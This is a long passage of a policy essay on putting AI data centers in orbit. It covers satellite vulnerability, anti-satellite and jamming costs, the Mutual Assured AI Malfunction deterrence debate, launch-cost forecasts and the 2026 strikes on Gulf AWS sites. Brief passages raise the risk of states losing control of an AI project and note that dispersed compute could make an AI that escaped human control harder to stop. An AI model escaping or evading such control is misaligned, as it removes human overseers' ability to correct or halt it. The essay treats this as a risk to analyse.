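Ivan Oelrich, Paul van Hooft and Stephen Biddle are less confident that numbers favor the defender. In *Anti-Satellite Warfare, Proliferated Satellites, and the Future of Space-Based Military Surveillance* (2024), they think large fleets of small satellites will not make the battlefield transparent enough to change land warfare fundamentally, provided armies protect themselves with ground-based jammers and lasers. According to the Saltzman Institute's *Stephen Biddle in Journal of Strategic Studies*, they trace successive measures and countermeasures and find that jamming and dazzling would keep a systematic advantage if armies used them well.

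An army can hide its troops without destroying any satellites, by interfering only with those that can see the troops, during the minutes when they can see them. A larger constellation makes this harder because more satellites pass over at once, but the army can reuse its equipment and doesn't have to attack every satellite.

Jamming would help an attacker less against an orbital data center than against a spy satellite. A spy satellite has to observe the place the enemy wants to hide, so the enemy knows where to put the jammer. A computing satellite can send its results by laser through another satellite to a ground station on the far side of the world, and they can travel by cable from there. Jamming would matter more if soldiers at the front needed answers directly from orbit, because they would have to receive them by radio within range of enemy jammers.

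Burdette, again drawing on the three, suggests that high-altitude aircraft might get around the cost problem by launching large salvos of cheap interceptors, which would need much smaller rockets than missiles fired from the ground. If China built these, Burdette thinks, the size of a constellation alone would no longer be enough to prevent a mass attack, and the fear of debris and escalation would become particularly important.

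### Denying the first-mover advantage

The American military has made this reasoning part of its doctrine. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Force Vector 2025* (2025) describes space as "at present" a place where offense dominates, which encourages attacks without warning. The service wants to spread its capabilities over satellites that can absorb an attack and recover quickly, a form of deterrence by denial meant to make a first strike "impractical and self-defeating."

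The Space Force's description of space as offense-dominant is hard to reconcile with Burdette's findings from the same year. Timing explains part of the difference, since Burdette sees the attacker's advantage shrinking as large constellations replace small fleets, and the Space Force was describing conditions before that change is complete. A military service that wants money for new satellites also has some reason to stress the danger. The Space Force concedes that it has never fought a war in space and so lacks the clarity that combat would bring.

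Denying the first-mover advantage is one of three principles in a Space Force strategy called Competitive Endurance. The other two are to watch space closely enough to avoid surprise and to be able to disrupt or destroy enemy satellites without creating hazardous debris. This last principle works against the aim of making a first strike unattractive, because American weapons that threaten Chinese satellites give China a new reason to attack early. The Space Force is evidently aware of the problem, since it says it wants rivals to be neither desperate nor emboldened enough to start destructive fighting in orbit.

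In its 2025 study of deterring China, CNA similarly advised American planners to concentrate on denying China the advantage of a first strike and to treat deterring conflict in space as a secondary goal. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the study found that more resilient satellites, better surveillance of space, stronger counterspace forces and agreed norms could shrink that advantage and so have an effect much like deterrence.

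CNA thought such measures might deter the most escalatory attacks, like those that create debris or kill people, but doubted that the United States could deter every attack. Of the ten factors it examined, only the overall strength of the American armed forces and China's growing reliance on its own satellites seemed likely to help American deterrence.

### What changes when the satellites carry computers

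Inference is similar enough to communications that most of the argument still applies. Each satellite can answer requests separately, and the operator can send a request to any satellite with spare capacity. Losing one percent of the satellites reduces total capacity by about one percent, and the operator can drop its least important work first.

In a large training run, however, the chips need one another's results at every step, so if one satellite drops out, the rest have to stop. Suppose an attack gives each satellite a 0.1 percent chance of being destroyed on a given day. An operator that only answered requests would lose little capacity. But a run that needed 1,000 particular satellites would have about a 37 percent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of getting through the day without a loss, and less than a 0.1 percent chance of getting through a week.

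An interruption need not ruin a training run, because engineers regularly save copies of the model and can restart from the latest one. Over 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions but still kept the chips productive more than 90 percent of the time. On the ground, however, technicians can bring in a spare machine from the same building. In orbit, a spare would have to fly in the same tight cluster as the other satellites for its laser links to be fast enough, at least in a design like the one Google has sketched. The operator could keep spares in every cluster to avoid waiting for a launch, but it would then be paying for chips that sat idle in peacetime.

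The cost advantage also shifts toward the attacker. At SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton, an AI1 satellite would weigh about two tons, roughly three to eight times as much as the Starlink satellites that Burdette priced. At $6,500 per kilogram, SpaceX's price in Burdette's example of a 500 kg satellite, launching it would cost about $14 million, more than his highest estimate for the Chinese missile. Starship is supposed to make launches far cheaper, but the satellite's 72 processors would still cost millions of dollars. A missile could therefore once again destroy a satellite worth more than the missile. The operator would lose its cost advantage, but an attacker would still have to destroy thousands of satellites to cripple a large constellation.

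That protection disappears when one attack can disable many satellites together. Burdette notes that hacking gets harder as the number of separate computer networks grows, but not necessarily as the number of satellites does. A million Starmind satellites, all controlled by SpaceX, might run on only a few networks, and they would also depend on SpaceX's Starlink. Several independent operators would offer better protection than one very large fleet. However, Burdette finds that cyberattacks on SpaceX have accomplished little so far.

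Burdette also makes an exception for a nuclear explosion in orbit, which would not have to be aimed at each satellite. He thinks China's best options against a large constellation would be reversible interference, such as jamming, or an indiscriminate attack. He considers the nuclear option unlikely because China would have to start a nuclear war to use it, and because Chinese military writings increasingly favor limited, carefully chosen attacks in space.

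Singer and Chen (2024) are more worried. In *How Russia, China Envision Nuking US Satellites*, they trace Russian and Chinese interest in nuclear weapons for space to anxiety about large constellations, including Starlink. If they are right, large constellations make small attacks less useful but give a desperate government more reason to consider an enormous one.

The usual protection against such an attack is to use several orbits. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a report by the Mitchell Institute, an American aerospace think tank, that recommends spreading military satellites across low, medium and geostationary orbits so that a nuclear explosion in low orbit would not disable them all. Spreading out orbital data centers this way would be expensive. Companies plan to keep them in low orbits to reduce launch costs and signal delays, so even a million satellites would share one broad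 region of space.

Having many satellites also protects a constellation only once they are in orbit, which would take years for Starmind even if SpaceX met every deadline in its license. A rival that expected the finished constellation to be too large to disable might see the early years as its best chance to attack. The satellites would provide little computing power at that stage, so the rival would be attacking because of the computing power it expected the constellation to provide later.

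## The view that exposed data centers would deter reckless AI development

Supporters of the third view agree that orbital data centers would be exposed, but they see this as a safeguard against a reckless rush to build superintelligence. They draw on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal about data centers on the ground.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang modeled the name on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear standoff. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Schmidt, who used to run Google, now heads a rocket company and wants to put data centers in orbit.

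MAIM assumes that a state would feel threatened by a rival's superintelligence project however it turned out. The rival might quickly invent weapons that overwhelmed everyone else, or it might lose control of an AI that then endangered everyone. Other states would therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would also be able to, because the most advanced AI needs enormous data centers, depends on a fragile supply of chips and comes from companies with lax security. A government that expected sabotage would have less to gain from rushing to build superintelligence.

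In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider an "intelligence recursion" especially dangerous. This is when AI systems carry out AI research by themselves. A country a few months ahead could then make years of progress before its rivals caught up, so a small lead might become unbeatable.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of interference, from spying to open hostilities. The last column of this table extends it to orbit.

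| Step | Against a data center on the ground | Against one in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies and hackers learn what the project is doing | Much the same, since the engineers stay on the ground |
| Covert sabotage | Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training of a model | Hackers cause failures that look like ordinary faults |
| Open cyberattack | Hackers disrupt the cooling or a nearby power plant | Hackers seize the control system |
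| Physical attack | Missiles or saboteurs hit the building | ASAT weapons hit the satellites, or missiles hit their ground stations |
| Wider hostilities | The attacker threatens things unrelated to AI | The same |

Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to prepare cyberattacks, so that they will rarely need missiles. They also want data centers built in remote places, as the superpowers placed missile silos away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They advise against trying to make data centers invulnerable. Burying one would add years to its construction, greatly raise its cost, and make its heat hard to remove. Rivals might also think the owner was preparing to rush AI development, and attack before the site was finished.

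To keep the arrangement stable, states would tell one another which projects they would sabotage and how far they would go. They would leave ordinary AI services alone. They would also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so they wouldn't have to rely on spies to judge whether a project was dangerous.

### Applying the idea to orbit

The argument for orbit begins with a worry about satellites that nobody can destroy. A government that lost control of an AI project on the ground could send in soldiers or cut off the power, but it could do neither in orbit. If rivals also had no weapons that could reach the satellites, the owner could run even a very dangerous project without fearing an attack.

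Other countries couldn't be sure that a state's reckless recursive AI development threatened them, but they might think waiting too risky. If the state expected them to respond, it might not begin. This deterrence works only while rivals can carry out the threat, and putting data centers in orbit seems to ensure that they can. Other countries can track a satellite's path, and its owner can't move it into a bunker, whereas a state could at least try to bury data centers on the ground.

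Orbit also fits MAIM's advice to build data centers in remote places. Destroying a satellite need not kill anyone, which might make the threat easier to believe. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China seems unable to hit the American mainland with long-range missiles that Washington would recognize as non-nuclear. A strike on a data center in Texas could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war. A missile aimed at a satellite could still cause alarm at launch, but its path would soon show that it was not heading for an American city.

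### Weapons for states that cannot launch

China might eventually match the United States in launching satellites. Most other countries could not, and they would lose influence if AI computing moved to orbit. A country that hosts data centers today can tax them, regulate them or switch off their power, but it could do none of this to an American satellite.

Even without satellites or large rockets of their own, such countries could build ground-launched anti-satellite missiles and use them to interrupt a project they feared. These countries would also have less to lose from the debris than the state with the largest constellation. People who accept this argument may therefore conclude that the world would be safer if more countries had anti-satellite weapons, which is nearly the opposite of what most space diplomacy has tried to achieve.

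Even if the argument is right, this kind of deterrence carries serious dangers. Anti-satellite weapons are imprecise, and using them could start a larger war or harm the attacker's own satellites. The spread of these weapons might also make orbital data centers so expensive to insure that companies stopped building them. Some governments might welcome this, because they would regain influence if AI computing stayed on the ground.

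One country might also pull so far ahead in launches that it could add satellites faster than its rivals could build missiles to destroy them. It could then use its lead to dominate space, commercially or by force. Rivals would find it very hard to end that dominance, because the debris from a large attack would obstruct their own launches too. They might have to choose between accepting the country's terms and giving up much of their access to space.

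The cost of missiles suggests that this could happen quite early. Burdette estimated that a Chinese anti-satellite missile costs $5 million to $11 million, so one for each of the 100,000 Starmind satellites due by 2035 would cost $500 billion to $1.1 trillion. A smaller country might afford 50, for $250 million to $550 million, but even if all of them hit, they would destroy only 0.05 percent of the constellation. Such a country could threaten the computing power only by threatening to fill the orbit with debris or explode a nuclear weapon there.

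A training run would be an easier target than the whole constellation, because destroying a few satellites in a tight cluster can stall the run. But the recursion that MAIM's supporters fear most would also involve thousands of AI systems doing research at once. Much of that work would be inference, which an operator could move to the surviving satellites. Exposure would therefore restrain the operator of a small constellation more than the operator of a large one, although the large one would have far more of the computing power that makes a dash dangerous.

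### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A month after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Wildeford and Delaney, researchers at an American think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, published a detailed reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They doubted that the country with superintelligence would necessarily dominate the world. Progress might be gradual enough for rivals to stay close behind, or rivals might steal the finished model. They might also protect their nuclear weapons well enough to deter even a country with much better AI. A government that expected any of this would have less reason to risk a war.

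Even a government that feared domination might not attack. Countries regard training AI as normal business but firing missiles at data centers as an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even attacks short of a missile strike, such as cyberattacks, could be dangerous. China might reasonably prefer a future risk of American domination to an immediate risk of nuclear war. The United States, knowing this, might ignore the threat of attack.

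Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change when governments understand what is at stake. They write that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. They regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression, and sabotage as self-defense. This argument may persuade the country being left behind, but probably not the one that loses its satellites, especially if that country believes it was running an ordinary business.

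Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless, but they do not rule it out. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might accept such a risk again if a rival's AI was evidently improving itself rapidly.

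Delaney later guessed at probabilities for each step of the argument, taking the United States as the leader in AI and China as the country threatening sabotage. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60 percent chance that China would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gave a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

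If the data centers were in orbit, China might be more willing to attack them than sites on American soil, which would raise the second figure. But the United States might be less willing to back down if its constellation kept working after the attack, which would lower the third. If the second rose to 80 percent and the third fell to 40 percent, the overall chance would be about 22 percent, slightly less than before. These new figures are invented, but they illustrate how a threat can become more believable without becoming more effective.

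*Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile attack and would be dangerously unstable. Delaney similarly suggests that supporters of MAIM leave AI projects without the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can observe and disrupt them without using force. SpaceX seems unlikely to take this advice. Hackers have accomplished little against it so far, according to Burdette, and a well-defended constellation might leave a frightened rival with few options between spying on it and shooting at it.

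### Red lines

Unlike a nuclear attack, the development of superintelligence may not be obvious. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing" problem, in which a country adds computing power and automates research a little at a time, and no single step seems worth a war. Rivals may also be unable to see what is happening, which is the main objection to MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

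Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the recursion itself can serve as a red line, because a huge fleet of AI systems designing its own successors would be a distinct activity. They also think a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney adds that nobody has announced exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever shoot.

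These examples show that vague threats can work, but everyone can recognize a blackout or an aircraft in the wrong airspace. MAIM lacks that advantage because AI research is passing from people to machines gradually. Rendall and colleagues think the use of AI agents to write code for AI development may already be an early stage of this shift. A rival might watch for years, until people had stopped contributing altogether, without finding a good moment to object.

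A fast recursion could make the problem worse because rivals would notice it too late. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns about superintelligence, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if necessary. The timing matters because, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) makes clear, the whole scheme assumes that outsiders can watch AI advance toward a dangerous level and stop it before it gets there.

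Early, limited attacks could help show which AI projects a state would not tolerate. The state might first disrupt a project briefly, then do more damage if the work continued, giving both sides time to negotiate. In orbit, however, the target could easily mistake a brief attack for one of the routine failures of a large constellation. The crisis channels that Javed proposes in the Lowy Institute article would help because they would include cloud providers as well as satellite operators, and these companies would probably be the first to know whether a failure was unusual.

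### Whether vulnerability or resilience keeps the peace

Mutual assured destruction restrained the superpowers because neither could disarm the other by striking first. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses this logic by making the threat of attacking first a permanent part of the relationship between great powers. He and two colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each side would study the other's projects almost to the point of paranoia.

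Hendrycks and Khoja find comparisons with nuclear retaliation unhelpful. Under MAIM, they say, a state disrupts a project before the project can harm it, as the United States has done with Iran's nuclear program. They add that sabotage can discourage a rival even if nobody can prove who was responsible. They call this pre-emption, but most of it would be preventive, because states would be acting on fear of a rival's future power. They also argue that the danger comes from the race itself, and that without MAIM states would still be tempted to attack and would have fewer agreed limits.

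One defender of MAIM, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, agreed that poor visibility and doubts about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. The defender also called threatening all-out retaliation for sabotage a plausible but destabilizing way to protect an AI project. Wildeford and Delaney offer a similar alternative, in which the United States could harden its data centers, conceal its progress and promise severe retaliation. They admit this would be risky.

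Other critics would make AI harder to disrupt without also trying to win the race. A proposal called Mutual AI Redundant Safeguards, or MARS, would spread data centers and their power supplies widely, eventually beyond the Earth. It borrows from computer security, where a defender can seldom make an attack impossible but can make it not worth attempting. It also relies on the fact that a finished model is a file, so destroying one data center won't destroy the model if copies exist elsewhere. The proposal concedes that this could make an AI that escaped human control harder to stop.

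RAND researchers have developed similar ideas. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends making America's AI industry more resilient and preparing defenses against AI-enabled weapons, so that the country can avoid disaster however the race goes. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and protect their own in case the promises fail. His plan depends on progress being gradual and uneven, with neither country suddenly becoming unbeatable. If he is wrong, the pressure to break the promises would be greatest when they were most needed.

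Supporters of MARS see an advantage in moving AI off the Earth because they expect the chips to be safer there, while supporters of orbital MAIM expect them to be easier to threaten. Both could be right about different places. An anti-satellite missile can reach low orbit in minutes, so satellites there would have to rely on their numbers for safety. Data centers on Mars would be much harder to attack, but a signal takes between about three and 22 minutes to get there, which would make them useful for storing backup copies and poor at answering questions from Earth.

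### The danger to ordinary projects

If rivals can destroy a reckless project, they can also destroy an ordinary one. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a state thinks there is a chance *q* that its rival's project is a dash for superintelligence. Letting a dash succeed would cost the state *L*, and attacking the project would cost it *c*, whatever the project turned out to be. If letting an ordinary project continue costs nothing, attacking looks better when

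q > c/L.

Suppose *L* is 100. If attacking a data center on the ground risked a terrible war, and so carried an expected loss of 60, the state would need to be more than 60 percent sure that the project was dangerous. If attacking satellites carried an expected loss of only 20, the threshold would fall to 20 percent. The threat against a real dash would be more believable, but the state might also attack a project that was nearly four times as likely to be harmless as dangerous.

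The owner has to make a calculation too. Let *r* be the chance of an attack if it makes a dash and *s* the chance if it holds back. If an attack would cost it *D*, and it expects to gain *G* from a dash before counting the risk of attack, holding back is better when

(r − s) × D > G.

The owner therefore responds to how much a dash raises its chance of being attacked. Suppose it would lose 100 from an attack and gain 50 from a dash. If rivals would attack a dash 90 percent of the time and an ordinary project 10 percent of the time, dashing adds 80 to the owner's expected loss, which is more than it would gain, so it should hold back. If they would attack ordinary projects 60 percent of the time, dashing adds only 30, so the owner might as well dash. Easier attacks help deterrence only if rivals can tell which projects are ordinary and leave them alone.

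The advice to leave ordinary services alone would be difficult to follow in orbit because the same satellites could run both those services and a dangerous project. An operator might use them to answer customers' questions in the morning and to run automated AI researchers in the afternoon. The advice works better when a dangerous project has its own building, which inspectors could visit more easily than thousands of satellites.

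A proportionate attack would stop the dangerous work and leave the rest running. Hackers might manage this if they could reach the software, perhaps in a way the owner could later reverse. A missile could not, because it would destroy the satellite and end every service it provided. If the owner's hospitals, banks or soldiers also relied on the constellation, the owner might reasonably see an attack meant to slow AI research as an attack on the country.

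A smaller country's anti-satellite missiles would also be tempting targets early in a crisis, like any exposed counterspace weapon. Hiding them would reduce the temptation, but a superpower would then find it harder to judge how many satellites it might lose. If it underestimated the threat, it might not be deterred.

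## Whether losing orbital compute would cripple a state

All three views assume that a state would badly miss its orbital compute. Whether it would depends on how much of its essential computing had moved to orbit, and on how quickly computers on the ground could take the work back. Suppose a country has a share *f* of its compute in orbit, and that the work it can't do without, such as running its banks, hospitals and armed forces, needs a share *e* of the total. If it lost every satellite, it could still do this work as long as

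e ≤ 1 − f

and the work reached the surviving computers in time. A country with 4 percent of its compute in orbit could cope by postponing less important jobs. A country with 60 percent in orbit that needed half of its compute for essential work would be in serious trouble. Only in the second case would *b*, the cost of absorbing a first strike, rise much. The inequality leaves out work that only a satellite can do, which matters most to armed forces.

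### How much compute could be in orbit

*Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (May 2026), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates the five-year cost of a gigawatt of compute. Chips account for $25.6 billion in every case.

| Where the gigawatt is | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| On the ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| On the ground, with its own solar panels and gas backup | $36.8 billion |
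| On the ground, with its own solar panels and batteries | $42.5 billion |
| In orbit, with launches at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit, with launches at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, with launches at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

Orbital data centers become competitive when launch costs about $100 per kilogram, and it cost about $1,500 per kilogram when Forethought wrote. To reach the lower price, SpaceX would have to fly both stages of Starship about ten times each. By early 2026 SpaceX had reused a booster but not the upper stage, which has to survive a much hotter return. Canales notes that Starship had reached orbit only twice by December.

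Forethought thinks orbit probably won't hold a meaningful share of AI computing capacity before 2030 but could take much of the new capacity, perhaps most of it, during the 2030s. In its slow case, Starship doesn't become rapidly reusable until mid-2030, and about 1,100 launches in 2031 put roughly 4 gigawatts into orbit. By then, companies might have built about 100 gigawatts on the ground. In its fast case, rapid reuse arrives in 2027, more than 10,000 launches follow, and up to 100 gigawatts are running in orbit by the end of 2030. Forethought assumes that AI doesn't transform the economy first, and acknowledges that it had few good precedents for estimating the timing.

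If all the orbital compute were American and the United States had half of the 100 gigawatts on the ground, about 7 percent of its compute would be in orbit in the slow case and two thirds in the fast case. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev 2026) uses projections in which the average load of American data centers grows by 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts a year between 2023 and 2028. At that pace, the country could replace the 4 gigawatts lost in the slow case with five to fourteen months of ordinary construction. Replacing the 100 gigawatts lost in the fast case would take more than a decade, though a country that could launch that much could presumably build faster on the ground too.

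The United States would also be more exposed than its rivals, because for some years China could threaten American orbital compute while having little of its own to lose. Forethought estimates that Starship's competitors are about three to five years behind, and China's largest planned rocket, the Long March 9, is unlikely to fly before 2030.

### Reasons to doubt the larger forecasts

Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, doubts that cheap launches would be enough to make orbital data centers competitive. Turyshev estimates that they need between 34 and 59 kg of spacecraft for each kilowatt that reaches their chips. At 40 kg per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt data center would weigh 40,000 tons, and launching it would cost $60 billion at $1,500 per kilogram or $4 billion at $100. On the ground, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt.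 To match that, an operator could spend no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launching the spacecraft combined. If construction alone cost more than that, orbit wouldn't be competitive even with free launches.

SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton equals only 14 kg per kilowatt, which would raise Turyshev's limit to between $700 and $2,800. Much of the disagreement about cost therefore depends on whether SpaceX can make the satellites as light as it says.

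The satellites also have to keep working. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of the chips fail each year, as in one of Meta's ground clusters, and that nobody can replace them, so a satellite would lose 38 percent of its compute in five years. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Scientific American that elaborate cooling systems would add more ways to fail, and that even tiny failure rates become large problems at the scale Musk plans.

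SpaceX told investors that reaching orbital AI at scale would take "significantly more" AI chips "than are currently available to us," according to Tom's Hardware, a computing news site. It hopes Terafab, a chip-making project with Tesla and Intel, will help, but neither partner has to stay in the project. According to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), American law requires companies to disclose such risks, and the disclosures protect them from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't prove SpaceX expects to fail. But Forethought also thinks chips, rather than rockets, may eventually limit how fast orbital compute grows.

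A shortage of chips would make a state more dependent on its satellites. If a state is short of electricity but has plenty of chips, orbital compute adds to what it can run on the ground. It might have 100 gigawatts on the ground and add 20 in orbit, and losing the satellites would still leave it with 100. If chips are scarce, the 20 gigawatts in orbit use chips that would otherwise have gone to the ground. The state then has only 80 gigawatts on the ground, and an attack that destroyed the satellites would leave it with less compute than if it had never launched them.

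### Training and inference

Losing the satellites would do more harm in an AI race if states trained their best models in orbit. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) compares a ground data center of 8,000 racks, drawing about a gigawatt, with 8,000 satellites carrying one rack each. Van Berkel assumes that every rack holds a copy of the AI model and works on different text. After each training step, all the racks have to average the corrections they have calculated.

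The satellites' training speed is limited by how much data can pass from one half of the machines to the other. Van Berkel puts this at 28,800 terabytes a second for machines on the ground, 10 for satellites in a cube formation, each exchanging data by laser with six neighbors, and 2.25 for a flat sheet of satellites. He estimates that the machines do about 500,000 arithmetic operations for each byte that has to cross. The cube could therefore do about 5 quintillion operations a second, compared with about 2,000 quintillion on the ground, so training would take around 400 times as long. Van Berkel calls his model crude and says only that training in orbit might cost more than 100 times as much.

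The result depends heavily on the speed of the lasers. Van Berkel assumes links of 100 gigabits a second. *AsterMind V1* forecasts 400 for the next Starlink lasers, which would still leave the cube about 100 times slower. Google's engineers envision links of 10 terabits a second over short distances. By the same arithmetic, these would leave it about four times slower, before counting the delay as data passes through many satellites. Van Berkel thinks that competitive training in orbit isn't credible within two to three years and that even ten looks optimistic. Better algorithms might make it possible sooner. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, for example, separate groups of machines exchange results only once every few hundred steps, though a method that works on small models may not work as well on the largest.

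Van Berkel is more hopeful about inference, which a single satellite can handle, and Forethought expects inference to move to orbit first. An attack on satellites running inference would interrupt services without destroying the models, since the operator would have copies on the ground. The operator could send requests to ground computers and, if those were full, pause a training run to make room. The country would keep its AI services but fall behind in developing the next model, which would matter more over a year than over a week.

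Forethought points out that satellites have no visitors or maintenance staff who could steal a model, and suggests that a company could train a model in orbit and never send it down. If an attacker then destroyed the satellites, the company would have no copy on the ground and could lose the model permanently. The company could avoid this danger by training the model on the ground and keeping the original when it uploads a copy.

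### What happened when data centers came under attack

The war with Iran provides some evidence of how well users cope when they lose data centers. Early on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones attacked data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Fortune (2026) reports that drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires did further damage.

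AWS divides each region into separate sites called zones. Customers use the zones as backups for one another, which protects against a fire or power failure at one site. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this made the standard recovery plans fail. The outage disrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery.

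Many services returned within days. The ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery company Talabat were soon running again, according to EnterpriseAM, a business news service that had also gone offline. EnterpriseAM recovered by moving to another AWS region and restoring missing data from its own computers. At that point, the Abu Dhabi bank ADCB still had no working app or contact center.

The data centers took far longer to repair, partly because Iran kept attacking. Drones disrupted AWS in Bahrain again later in March. At the end of April, with a ceasefire in effect, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected repairs to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In July, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS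 ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that by September 15, the Bahrain region was effectively offline and AWS had given up on recovering data stored only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

So a country can lose data centers for half a year without losing most of their services for that long. This is fairly good evidence that a state could withstand a small loss of orbital compute, because inference requests are easier to move than a bank's records. It is poor evidence about a large loss, because AWS had a worldwide network to take over from a few damaged sites, and no such reserve would exist if most of a country's compute were in orbit. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity already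 is.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that American forces use AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but that the military didn't disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. The case is therefore little evidence of how much militaries depend on AI.

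The attacks may have done more lasting damage to investment. OpenAI was supposed to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE, but more than a year after the announcement nobody had signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The fighting may not be the only cause of the delay. The UAE is considering putting data centers underground. A rival that wanted to slow the growth of orbital compute might similarly hope that a few successful attacks would scare off investors and insurers.

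### Small amounts of compute that armies may need

Military processing in orbit could become vital while commercial orbital compute is still small. Missile warning, missile defense and aircraft tracking all need results within seconds or minutes. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for only about three to five minutes after launch, and an aircraft flying at 900 km an hour covers 15 km in one minute.

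Computers on the satellites can save time by reducing the amount of data to send. A radar satellite may collect gigabits of raw data every second, but a list of the positions and speeds of 1,000 aircraft, at 100 bytes each, comes to less than one megabit. The satellite can send that list straight to a ship or an interceptor without waiting for a distant data center to analyze the raw data.

Turyshev expects this kind of work to make sense well before orbital data centers can compete for ordinary customers on Earth. The armed forces don't need computing in orbit to be cheaper per kilowatt if computing on the ground would deliver the answer too late.

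Losing even a small amount of orbital compute could leave missile defenses without the tracking data they need to aim. In May 2026, the American military awarded SpaceX $4.16 billion for satellites that track moving targets, and Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, would need similar tracking. At Forethought's price of $35 billion per gigawatt, the whole award would buy only 0.12 gigawatts of orbital compute, and much of the money will presumably go to sensors and launches instead. If 500 tracking satellites each used 5 kilowatts for processing, they would draw 2.5 megawatts, as much as about 21 of SpaceX's AI1 satellites. That is less than a thousandth of the compute in Forethought's slow case.

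Ground computers couldn't fully take over, because the country would have lost its sensors along with the processors. A radar on the ground can't detect a cruise missile flying at 100 meters until it comes within about 40 km, because the Earth's curve hides it. Radar aircraft can detect it from much farther away, and older warning satellites in geostationary orbit can still detect the heat of a missile launch. The loss would therefore be most dangerous if the armed forces had let these alternatives decline.

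None of this necessarily makes a commercial fleet like Starmind vital. If the tracking satellites do their own processing, an attacker could destroy every commercial data center in orbit without blinding the missile defenses. Starmind would matter more if the military used it to combine data from hundreds of satellites or to assign interceptors to missiles. That work may need more computing than one sensor satellite has, and the answer may still have to arrive within a minute. The case for a crippling first strike is therefore strongest when the target is a small military network or the part of a commercial fleet that serves it. A rival that couldn't identify that part might attack more of the fleet than it needed to.

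### Whether a rival would attack the ground first

In Forethought's slow case, more than 90 percent of the compute would be on the ground, so a rival that wanted to reduce American computing power as a whole would have to attack data centers there. Iran could attack data centers in the Gulf because they were within range of its drones. China would find it much harder and riskier to attack sites in Virginia or Texas. But a rival could also attack the facilities that launch, supply and connect the satellites.

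If a rival destroyed the launch sites, the satellites already in orbit would keep running, and the constellation would shrink slowly as its chips failed and its satellites wore out. If 9 percent of the chips failed each year and a fifth of the satellites reached the end of a five-year life, the constellation would lose about 27 percent of its compute in the first year. A rival might find such a strike worthwhile if it expected a long war or wanted to stop the constellation from growing, but it would gain little in a crisis that might end within a month.

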